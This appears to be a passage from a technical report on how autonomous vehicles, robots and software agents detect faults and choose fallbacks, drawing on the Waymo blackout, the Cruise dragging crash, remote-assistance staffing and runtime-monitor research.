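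Another fresh agent received the same record and was also told about the lid. It closed the empty gripper, lowered it slowly over the box and again felt contact at 6.1 cm. It pushed the lid aside and put all four cubes in the right boxes.

The contact was the same in both retries. A wall and a lid can both stop a cube at that height, but a lid also stops it further in, so the second agent already had evidence against its explanation. It didn't use that evidence because it never considered a lid. The flood monitor with no entry for leaf-covered water has the same problem.

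There were other cases like the lid. Xie and colleagues took failed first attempts from eight tasks and gave new agents different amounts of information before a single retry.

| Information about the failure | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Also the measured error | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| Also the physical cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
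| Also a repair that works | 83% | 86% | 58% |

These percentages come from only 14 to 18 failures per model, each retried twice, so small differences mean little, but the improvement from knowing the cause is large for all three models. On tasks where the failure was hard to see, telling Opus 5.5 to verify every goal raised its success rate from 0% to only 13%, compared with 88% when it knew the cause.

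The researchers then wrote a short set of instructions for the agents. These tell an agent to make a small, reversible test before any action that is hard to undo, and to investigate unexpected contact instead of explaining it away. The test must also obey the task's rules, so an agent that may pull a board only once can't make a trial pull. With these instructions, GPT-6.1-Sol's success within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, although its first-attempt success rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%. The instructions also told agents to recheck finished steps and change their approach after a failure, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the tests.

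### Asking a person

A remote person can supply an explanation that the software lacks. The response policy can use that person's answers as evidence, as it uses sensor readings, but the answers are slow to arrive and sometimes wrong, and the rest of the fleet shares the same person.

Waymo's remote staff answer questions and suggest routes but don't drive the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The typical network delay is 0.15 to 0.25 seconds each way. Waymo told a US Senate inquiry that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds" and that the car resolves most questions itself before anyone answers. An answer that takes a few seconds could be too late for a car that has 2.9 seconds to decide, and the slowest answers matter more than the average.

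The person the monitor asks can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport-accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin in January 2026. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but a remote agent replied "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt.

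Waymo says its cars can reject advice. Senator Markey's office, which ran the Senate inquiry, argues that this incident casts doubt on the companies' claims that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A policy that treats a person's answer as a sensor reading would update its belief less when people often get that kind of question wrong. Strong evidence of flashing lights could then outweigh a mistaken "No".

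A person who sees only the car's camera images may repeat the car's error. If the images don't show how deep the water is, the person has to guess too. Asking is more useful when the person knows something beyond what the images show, such as a flood warning for that street.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests spiked, a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

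Waymo (2026) told the California regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The first hours passed without notable problems. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 Waymo suspended its ride service. The cars were designed to wait until somebody answered.

The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in that period, not all of them at dark signals. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA (2026), the city's transportation authority, reports "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but this figure appears to count stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. It also reports that staff or first responders had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and that others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that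 caused the power cut. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, and that one message can reduce how often hundreds of cars there need to ask. Suppose a car is 90% sure that a signal is off and not just hard to see, and it needs to be 99% sure to cross without asking. If news of a blackout multiplies the odds that the signal is off by 50, from 9:1 to 450:1, the car becomes 99.8% sure.

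The message can also give hundreds of cars false information if the marked region includes streets that still have power. Even when it is correct, it doesn't establish who has right of way. As Hogan points out, police often direct traffic by hand during an outage, so a car that has been told the signal is dead still has to check for an officer.

Outside experts mostly criticised the company's planning. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. A paper co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley, published two months before the power cut, proposed that regulators make robotaxi companies rehearse emergencies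 in simulations (quoted in Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that a car waiting in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, has not reached a minimal risk condition. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. Answering their requests in the order they arrive may not clear such a jam, because the car at the front has to move first. He suggests that poor handling of the request queue may have made the delays worse, but says this is speculation.

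### Why staffing for average demand fails

A condition that affects many cars at once can quickly overwhelm remote staff. Suppose a company has 600 cars, each car asks for help once an hour on average, and each answer takes one person half a minute. An average of ten requests arrive per minute, enough to keep five people busy. The company employs eight people, who together can answer 16 requests per minute. If the cars' requests are independent, the average wait for someone to become free is under two seconds.

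Then the power fails across the city, and every moving car needs confirmation once every ten minutes, so requests jump to 60 per minute. A waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue eventually levels off, but by then most of the fleet has stopped.

| Time since the power failed | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 173 | 11 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 278 | 17 minutes |
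| 30 minutes | 418 | 26 minutes |
| Long run | 440 | 27.5 minutes |

With twice the staff, 280 cars would still end up waiting. Answering 60 requests per minute takes at least 30 people, nearly four times the normal number.

When requests are independent, a bigger fleet is easier to staff because one car's busy hour offsets another's quiet one. But a power cut affects all the cars at once, so a bigger fleet produces a longer queue, and a storm can have the same effect. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that Waymo suspended service in San Francisco again in November 2026 after several cars that couldn't get through flooded streets caused traffic jams.

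Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, offer a better staffing rule for requests that arrive in batches. In their main example, a car that foresees trouble sends its situation to a support centre. The centre simulates many possible futures and asks a different person about each, so that the answers are ready before the car needs them. The company then chooses the number of staff, s, so that

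P(Q + B > s) ≤ ε,

where Q is the number of requests already in the system, B is the size of the next batch and ε is the accepted chance of running out of people. They conclude that remote support needs far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car.

The rule is only as reliable as the batch sizes it assumes. Daw and colleagues treat batches as independent draws from one distribution, and their batches come mainly from one car's simulated futures. To use the rule for a power cut, a company would have to include batches as large as its whole fleet. Keeping enough staff for such a batch would be expensive, so the company would also need to reduce the number of questions, for example by sharing information about the outage or taking cars off the road early.

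### What the policy must specify

If a monitor can ask a person, its response policy needs to specify how long to wait for an answer, what to do in the meantime, and what to do if no answer comes. The table gives possible rules for the flood and for a dark signal.

| | Flooded road | Dark traffic signal |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | the latest decision point | 20 seconds after reaching the stop line |
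| While waiting | brake to 20 mph | stay behind the stop line, clear of the junction |
| If no answer comes | stop before the water | cross as at a four-way stop if the risk is within the limit; otherwise turn off and park |

The waiting behaviour must keep the action in the last row possible. A car that waits in the middle of a junction may find traffic on every side when the deadline passes. (How a stopped car can leave its position safely is part of choosing the fallback.)

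The last row also has to cover cases where the connection works but the queue is long. Waymo told the Senate inquiry that its cars look for a place to pull over if they lose a stable connection, but a car waiting in a queue may still have one. The driverless-truck company Aurora (2026) described a broader rule, under which its trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds for any reason.

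An answer can also arrive after the deadline, when the car is already stopping or the scene has changed. The car should then check the answer against its current readings before acting on it, because a "yes" given when the junction was empty no longer applies once a fire engine is coming through.

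## Choose the fallback: stop, move away or hand over

If the car runs out of time to gather evidence, the response policy must choose a fallback. For road vehicles, this is nearly always some kind of stop. But the car may have to drive to a suitable place first, and somebody has to decide when it can set off again.

### What a minimal risk condition is

SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines a *minimal risk condition* as a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). The *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the movement that gets the vehicle into that condition, such as braking in its lane or pulling onto the hard shoulder.

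The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading, because the definition doesn't require the risk to be minimal, or even acceptable. Brettin and colleagues therefore distinguish it from a *safe state*, in which the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. A car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway may be in a minimal risk condition, but few people would call it safe.

New UN rules on automated driving use a more modest term, *mitigated risk condition*. A proposed amendment from May replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to *ADS* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the rules, but they are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation No. 185 to the participating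 countries on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE noted in April that the draft didn't require companies to report when a car completed a stop in an unsafe place. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place.

### When less motion means more risk

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) identifies the assumption behind these stops, that a vehicle reduces its risk by reducing its motion. This is true of dangers that the vehicle's own motion creates, since a stationary car can't run into a wall. But other vehicles may hit the stopped car or be unable to get past it, and driving to a stopping place can also be dangerous.

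A rough way to compare stopping places is to add up the expected losses from getting there, waiting and leaving:

total = m + wt + r,

where m is the loss from the manoeuvre, w is the loss per minute of waiting, t is the waiting time in minutes, and r is the loss from leaving. Here are some invented numbers for a motorway:

| Fallback | m | w | r | Total after 2 minutes | Total after 30 minutes |
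|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 62 |
| Pull onto the hard shoulder | 6 | 0.1 | 3 | 9.2 | 12 |

Stopping in the lane is better only if the car can leave within about 3.7 minutes, so the choice depends on how quickly help arrives as well as on the road. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) cites earlier work that similarly judges a stopping condition by how often vehicles resort to it, how risky the position is and how quickly they can resolve it.

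The table treats m as known, but it can depend on a hidden condition, such as whether someone is under the car.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both documents.

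The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The robotaxi was tracking both her and the Nissan. While she was in its lane, it sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. The predicted paths then indicated that she and the Nissan would collide, but the software checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path.

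| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
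| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest with a wheel on her legs |

Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian. The robotaxi could have avoided her only by braking the moment she landed. Koopman argues that it should have slowed down earlier, while she was in the crosswalk, as California law appears to require.

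The movement after the first stop was a separate failure. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly based on the type of object and the location of the impact. It treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible pedestrian, so it didn't matter here that it no longer reliably recognised her as a person. But it had also lost track of her position. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software wrongly concluded that she had hit the side of the car.

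The software would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal impact. For a side impact, it ordered a less drastic response, a stop in the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but a map error made the software reject the position and look for another.

The robotaxi had other evidence that something was wrong. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not identify them as a person's. The wheels also slipped as her body resisted the car's movement. This slipping eventually triggered a stop, without which the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. As in the F-16 rescue, the system responded to a danger it had not identified, but this time it responded too late.

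Staying still was in the common safe set because it would have been acceptable under either diagnosis. After a side impact, the stopped car would have blocked a lane for a while, and with a person underneath, it would not have dragged her. The software instead acted on a single diagnosis, which was wrong.

A short wait would also have provided more evidence. The car paused for only 0.05 seconds, so the remote staff connected after the dragging had begun. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that Cruise may have programmed the car to pull over immediately because the public had criticized its cars for blocking traffic. The published reports don't give that reason.

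### What Cruise left out

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise played or tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it. Reporters saw a version of the video that left out the dragging, and Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October.

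Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead them. Cruise commissioned that investigation, and Koopman recommends assuming that it presents the company as favourably as possible.

Staff at Cruise also did not pass information along within the company. According to interview notes, remote staff saw the woman on the car's bonnet and heard bumps, yet the company first rated the event internally as a "minor collision". There is no sign that Cruise questioned these staff until more than a week later.

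The omission matters for safety engineering as well as for trust. If an account leaves out the dragging, the event looks like an accident that the car could hardly have avoided, and nobody would think to examine the fallback.

*GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software* (Krisher, 2023) reported in November that Cruise was recalling all 950 cars to install software that would keep a car stationary in similar cases. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so by that estimate the chance of such a crash so far was between about 5% and 40%.

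The new rule protects a person under the car only if the car also stays still when its software cannot determine where the impact was. If the rule applied only after the software identified a frontal impact, the same sensor error could prevent it from being applied.

### When staying still is dangerous

A car that always stayed still after stopping would create other dangers. Tandon and colleagues list several public incidents:

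- In 2023, San Francisco's transport agency reported that robotaxis had repeatedly stopped in traffic lanes and blocked buses, light rail and streetcars.
- The same year, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of the city's North Beach district and could not clear the road.
- During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.
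- In 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle.

The power cut in San Francisco caused many more such stops. These cases can occur without the car hitting anything, so a safety record that counts only collisions would miss them.

The list shows that these failures happen but not how often, because it doesn't count the stops that caused no trouble. The paper also appears to misdescribe the Cruise accident. It attributes the extra harm to a sudden stop, but the investigation shows that the harm came from the car moving again.

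On a railway crossing, the right response can change within seconds. Suppose a car has hit something on a crossing and a person may be underneath it. The warning lights come on 25 seconds before a train arrives, and the car needs 8 seconds to get clear. So it can stay still for up to 17 seconds after the lights come on while it checks its cameras and someone looks at the scene remotely.

If nobody has established by then whether a person is trapped, the car should move. Moving may drag a trapped person, but staying would leave that person in front of the train. Moving is now less harmful whether or not anyone is trapped, even though staying was better a few seconds earlier. A better policy is not to enter the crossing until there is room to leave it.

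### Leaving a stopped position

Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons why a car might make a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a power failure, flash ice or interference by a passenger. They found that the rules they reviewed contain little about what should happen after the manoeuvre.

Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle that has stopped may start moving again once its self-checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. A 2024 ISO standard always requires a human to be involved. In Germany, a remote operator checks the manoeuvres that the car proposes. In Switzerland, only a driver on the spot may move the car if the automated system can't.

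Self-checks alone are a weak safeguard. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that contributed to the Cruise accident, so a check limited to the car's own condition could have passed while the woman was underneath it.

Leaving may be the wrong choice even when the reason for stopping has gone. A car that stopped on a motorway's hard shoulder because of heavy rain could resume its trip when the rain ends, but an operator may reasonably decide that rejoining fast traffic is more dangerous than staying put.

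The operator can also "limp" the car to a better position, such as from a motorway lane to the shoulder. However, the connection may fail halfway, or the damaged car may swerve into the next lane. Other drivers may also be confused when a stationary car starts to move.

The hidden condition remains after a handover to a person. The operator has to work out what happened, check whether the cause has gone and plan a way back into traffic, often after a long quiet period and mostly with information from the stopped car. In the Cruise accident, however, the operators could add useful information because they could see and hear signs that the software had not interpreted.

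Sometimes staying and moving are both unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should not drive where its fallback could leave it in that position, even if it can handle normal driving there. They based their analysis on decision trees for five of the causes, which they developed in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people, so it helps designers find the choices but does not measure the risks.

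### Remote driving needs its own fallback

Brettin and colleagues apply a similar principle to remote driving, where a person steers the car over a radio link. Suppose an automated car reaches a construction site that its software can't handle, and a remote driver takes over. If the connection fails halfway through, the remote driver can't stop the car, and the automated system is in a place it wasn't designed for.

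Braking in a straight line may not be good enough. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers simulated a car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked this way with another vehicle behind it. They judged the fallback unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times.

A better connection would make failures rarer, but the manufacturer can't guarantee one because it doesn't control the mobile network. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose limiting remote driving to places where the car can make an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection, using a separate, purpose-built system. The remote driver could take the car through the construction site only if this system could stop it safely there.

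Other researchers have proposed keeping a clear corridor ahead of the car, long enough for it to brake. The car in the flood example would need about 14 metres at 20 mph. This protects whatever is in front of the car but not the vehicle behind it.

Brettin and colleagues demonstrate their proposal with an example rather than a road test. The proposal also makes remote driving less useful, because an automated car's fallback may not work in the places where the car most needs help.

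### A procedure for choosing

These cases suggest a way to choose fallbacks at design time.

1. **List the candidates.** Cruise had a scale of responses to faults. The car could finish its shift, complete its trip and return to base, pull over, steer clear of a junction before stopping, or stop quickly in its lane. The scale depended on how well the car could still drive. A complete list also needs responses to conditions outside the car, such as staying still until someone has checked underneath.
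2. **Test each candidate under every hidden condition.** Include the manoeuvre, the wait and the departure. If no candidate is acceptable under some condition, add a fallback or keep the car out of places where that condition can arise.
3. **Rank the candidates by reversibility.** Prefer one whose mistakes the car can correct later, and work out how long that remains true.
4. **Set the evidence needed before moving again.** Specify what the car must check, who can confirm it, and what happens if nobody does.

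The table applies the second and third steps to a car that has just hit something.

| Fallback | Nobody underneath | Person underneath | Can the car correct a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still on a quiet street | acceptable | acceptable | yes, by moving later |
| Stay still on a railway crossing | acceptable until the last moment to clear it | acceptable until the last moment to clear it | yes, until that moment |
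| Pull over immediately | acceptable | unacceptable | no |

Staying still is the first choice on the quiet street because it is acceptable under both conditions and leaves the option of pulling over later. It is also the first choice on the crossing, but only until a deadline.

For the fourth step, let p be the probability that someone is under the car, D the loss from dragging them, and W the extra loss from staying still. If moving is otherwise harmless, it has the lower expected loss when

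p < W/D.

Suppose D is 10,000. On a quiet street where staying adds a loss of 5, the car should move only if p is below 0.0005. If the car is blocking an ambulance and staying adds a loss of 500, the threshold rises to 0.05. The Cruise car's side-impact diagnosis would have needed to be extremely reliable to justify pulling over on a city street at night.

Koopman sets a stricter standard than this calculation. Before the car moves, the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car, must be unambiguous. That is a sensible default after a collision. But a car that can't meet the standard may be blocking an ambulance, so the policy also needs a way for people at the scene to check underneath and tell the car or its remote staff to move it. After the Cruise accident, emergency workers used the car's voice link to ask that it stay in place.

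### Recovery by software agents

Halting a software agent can also leave things in a bad state. If an agent is moving money between accounts and stops after the withdrawal but before the deposit, the money is missing from both. The fallback might be to finish the transfer, reverse it, or freeze the accounts and alert a person. An agent can avoid some half-finished states by proposing a group of changes and committing them together, a method that *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) formalises. That doesn't help with actions the agent can't take back, such as sending an email.

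Identifying a fault is often not enough to fix it. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) introduced 302 faults into a demonstration online shop made up of many small services, and tested whether language models could identify the faulty service and choose a recovery action. The strongest models, which could look up similar incidents, identified the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases but chose a valid recovery in only 36.8% to 60.3%.

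Even when these models identified both the service and the type of fault, they chose an invalid action 39.5% to 62.0% of the time. For example, a model might restart a service that couldn't find another service's network address, which leaves the address fault in place.

A fixed rule that assigned one kind of action to each type of fault did no better. Given the correct diagnosis every time, it produced a valid recovery in 59.9% of cases. The right action also depended on details such as which configuration to restore or which resource limit to change.

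Qi and colleagues then checked one model's plans on the running system. The benchmark had accepted 146 of the model's 302 plans as valid, and all 146 restored the service. The check did not count rejected plans, so some of those might have worked too.

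## Verify the monitor, the response rule and the fallback together

A response policy protects the car only if its parts work in sequence. The designers have to show three things:

- The monitor raises the alarm early enough for a response to work.
- The response is safe from every state that could have produced the alarm, including the unlikely ones.
- The fallback stays available until the car needs it.

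*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, lists the matching failures. The monitor's test may not cover the problem, the monitor may detect it late, or there may be no way to recover by then.

### How each part can pass while the whole fails

Suppose separate teams test the parts of the flood system.

| Part | Requirement | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | determine the depth before the car reaches the water | does so at 20 metres |
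| Response rule | order a stop whenever the monitor reports deep water | always does |
| Fallback | stop from 40 mph within 50 metres | stops in 49 |

The monitor, the response rule and the fallback each pass their own checks, but at 40 mph the alarm comes 29 metres too late, and the car enters the water at about 34 mph. Nobody wrote down the requirement that connects the three parts, which is that the alarm must come at least 49 metres from the water at 40 mph, or 14 metres at 20 mph.

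*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) requires designers to prove this connection before operation. Every Δt seconds, its monitor calculates how much longer the current controller can guarantee safety, and it switches to the fallback if the time left is Δt or less. The designers must therefore prove that the fallback is safe from every state with between 0 and Δt seconds left.

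That method assumes an instant switch. At 40 mph, the car travels 9 metres before its brakes start to work, so its monitor has to switch earlier. Zheng and colleagues advise allowing for the delays in sensing, computing and acting when setting the alarm.

*Physical AI* (2026) warns that a single fault can also disable several parts at once. Suppose a car misjudges the water on one approach in 100 and misses the hard shoulder equally often. Both errors would occur together on one approach in 10,000 if they were independent, but on one in 100 if mud on a camera always caused both. Tests of the separate parts would give the same results in either case, so the survey calls for tests of the whole system as well.

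### Proof from a hybrid model

A hybrid model combines continuous motion, such as a car slowing down, with discrete decisions, such as switching to a fallback. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, use one to connect a safety proof to a monitor. In their models, the controller chooses an action, the machine moves according to a differential equation, and the cycle repeats. The method works like this:

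1. Before operation, find a condition that is true at the start, stays true through every cycle and implies safety. This is called an *invariant*. For a car approaching a wall, it could be v² ≤ 2ad, the stopping rule from the start of this report.
2. Use a theorem prover to derive a formula that tests whether the model could have produced the latest measurement from the previous one.
3. During operation, evaluate the formula after each measurement. If it is true, the invariant still holds. If it is false, the safety proof no longer applies, and the fallback takes over.

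The slow reasoning happens in advance, so the monitor only has to do arithmetic while the car is moving.

Real brakes don't deliver exactly what the controller requests. Suppose a car is travelling at 18 m/s, the controller requests braking of 4 m/s², and the model allows an error of 0.5 m/s² either way. After half a second, the car should be travelling at between 15.75 and 16.25 m/s. If it is still travelling at 17 m/s, the braking was weaker than the model allows, and the monitor raises an alarm, detecting the slippery road without measuring its grip.

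Sensor errors need two checks. Before operation, the designers prove that the controller preserves the invariant for *every* possible true value within the sensor's error limit. During operation, the monitor checks that *at least one* possible true value within that limit fits the model.

A monitor that compares only successive readings can miss a slow drift. In Mitsch and Platzer's example, an aircraft measures another aircraft's constant speed with an error of at most 0.1. Two correct readings can differ by up to 0.2, so this monitor accepts any change up to that size. Their better monitor keeps track of the range of speeds that fits all the readings so far. The readings in the table are invented.

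| Reading | Speeds that fit this reading | Speeds that fit every reading so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | none |

No two successive readings differ by more than 0.15, so the simpler monitor raises no alarm, but the better one does at the fourth reading.

The theorem assumes that sensor errors never exceed the stated limit, and Mitsch and Platzer rely on a separate system that combines several sensors to remove faulty readings. The theorem also assumes that the controller is safe for every possible true value, and they leave the design of such a controller to others. The fallback may use only actions that the proof covers.

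The timing assumption matters most for a car. If the controller issues a bad command, the fallback can replace it before it takes effect. But if the road is icier than the model allows, the monitor can detect this only from the car's motion. The recovery theorem covers a fallback that starts from the last state that fitted the model, and the car has left that state by the time the monitor raises an alarm.

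They produced monitors for five systems, including a train controller and a ground robot. This took between 4 seconds and about 32 minutes per system when the model included sensor error. In simulations of a water tank with sensor error, about 6% of the steps that the monitor accepted should have raised an alarm.

### Calibrating an alarm on recorded runs

Nobody can state a firm error limit for a neural network that interprets camera images, because an unfamiliar scene can produce an error of any size. Sinha and colleagues' 2023 controller, a predecessor of AESOP, handles this with a fallback that doesn't need the network and an alarm calibrated on recorded failures.

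The fallback ends in a *recovery set*, a set of states where the system can stay safe using only the sensors that still work. For a drone that has lost its vision, these could be the states in which it has landed in a field. As in AESOP, the controller keeps planning a normal path and a recovery path that start with the same command. The recovery path must work for any position error up to a chosen limit. When the alarm comes, the drone follows the recovery path it planned at the previous step, while its vision was still reliable.

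The designers choose that limit. A larger one makes normal flight more cautious, and a smaller one triggers the fallback more often.

They calibrate the alarm as follows:

1. Record runs in which the true position is known.
2. In each run, find the first moment when the vision error exceeds the limit.
3. Note the anomaly score at that moment, which measures how unusual the camera image looks.
4. Set the alarm so that it would have caught nearly all of these failures.

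With 99 recorded failures and a risk setting δ of 0.05, the alarm goes off when the current score is higher than at least five of the 99. This is a form of *conformal prediction*, which turns a ranking among past examples into a probability without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. Images from the same run resemble each other, which would complicate the statistics, so the method uses only the first failure in each run.

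Sinha and colleagues proved that the system stays safe throughout a run with probability at least

1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D,

where n is the number of recorded failures and D is the statistical distance between the failures in the recordings and those in operation. With 99 failures and no change in conditions, the guarantee is 94%. If D is 0.2, it drops to 74%. D is zero if the mix of environments stays the same and the team collected its recordings with the same controller. Otherwise, calculating a useful limit on D takes further assumptions.

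A strict guarantee also needs many recorded failures. For a total risk of 5%, the team needs at least 20. With fewer, the alarm has to go off every time. For 0.1%, the team needs at least 1,000.

The experiments took place in simulation, and the drone tests used a perfect alarm. A drone with no fallback plan crashed when its vision failed during a landing. Another looked for a landing place only after its vision had failed, and came down on a road. The new controller slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had a recovery path to the far side.

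The team tested the calibrated alarm separately, on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft's vision network had been trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the runs could include rain or snow. The team calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. The share of missed failures stayed within the theoretical limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms at risk levels down to 5%. At a risk level of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have failed.

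The 900 test runs had the same mix of weather as the 100 calibration runs, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when conditions change.

A guarantee may also cover only one kind of error. Sinha and colleagues guarantee a limit on missed failures and measure false alarms by experiment. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) instead guarantees a limit on the probability of a false alarm over a whole run, and measures by experiment how accurately the monitor detects real problems.

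### Adjusting the threshold during operation

A monitor can also correct its threshold while it runs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a neural network to score the safety of each proposed action. An ordinary filter switches to a backup controller when the score falls below a fixed threshold. The paper's filter, ACoFi, adds a margin to the threshold and increases that margin when the network's scores turn out to be too optimistic.

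The margin depends on a number αₜ. The filter looks at how far past scores were too high and sets the margin to cover a share 1 − αₜ of them. After each step, it updates the number:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the latest score was too high by more than the margin and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 0.2 and a λ of 0.05, each error lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each step without one raises it by 0.01. When αₜ gets low enough, the filter always uses the backup.

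Over a long run, the share of errors approaches the target. If αₜ starts at 0.2, the share is within 0.17 of the target after 100 steps and within 0.017 after 1,000. This holds even if conditions change, because the filter keeps responding to its errors.

But the guarantee is an average over time. In 1,000 steps, the filter may make about 200 errors, and they could all come during the approach to one flood. An "error" means that the network's score for an action was much higher than the value it calculated one step later, not that an accident happened. A network that is consistently wrong about deep water might record no errors. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee and don't claim that the backup is safe.

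The table shows the average number of steps per run in which the network's safety score was too low.

| Simulation | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car, same conditions as in training, about 600 steps | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Simple car, random errors in speed and steering, about 600 steps | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Car among fixed and movable obstacles, 1,000 steps, target error rate 0.1 | 287 | 140 | 20 |

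In the obstacle task, the car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi. The improvement in the table's safety scores is large, but the network that guides the filter also produces those scores, so they are weaker evidence than a count of collisions.

### What happens when conditions shift

The guarantee for an alarm calibrated on recorded runs is also an average over the mix of conditions in the recordings. Suppose 95% of a car's vision failures happen in rain and 5% in snow. An alarm that misses every failure in snow and none in rain still meets a 5% limit on missed failures. If the car moves to a city where half the failures happen in snow, the alarm misses half of all failures.

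Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that such guarantees collapse when the environment differs from the one in training. Their planner uses a generative model to produce data for the new conditions, then widens its safety margins in case the generated data are wrong. The planner stayed safe under several kinds of shift in a simulator. Its guarantee depends on how well the designers have limited the gap between generated and real data.

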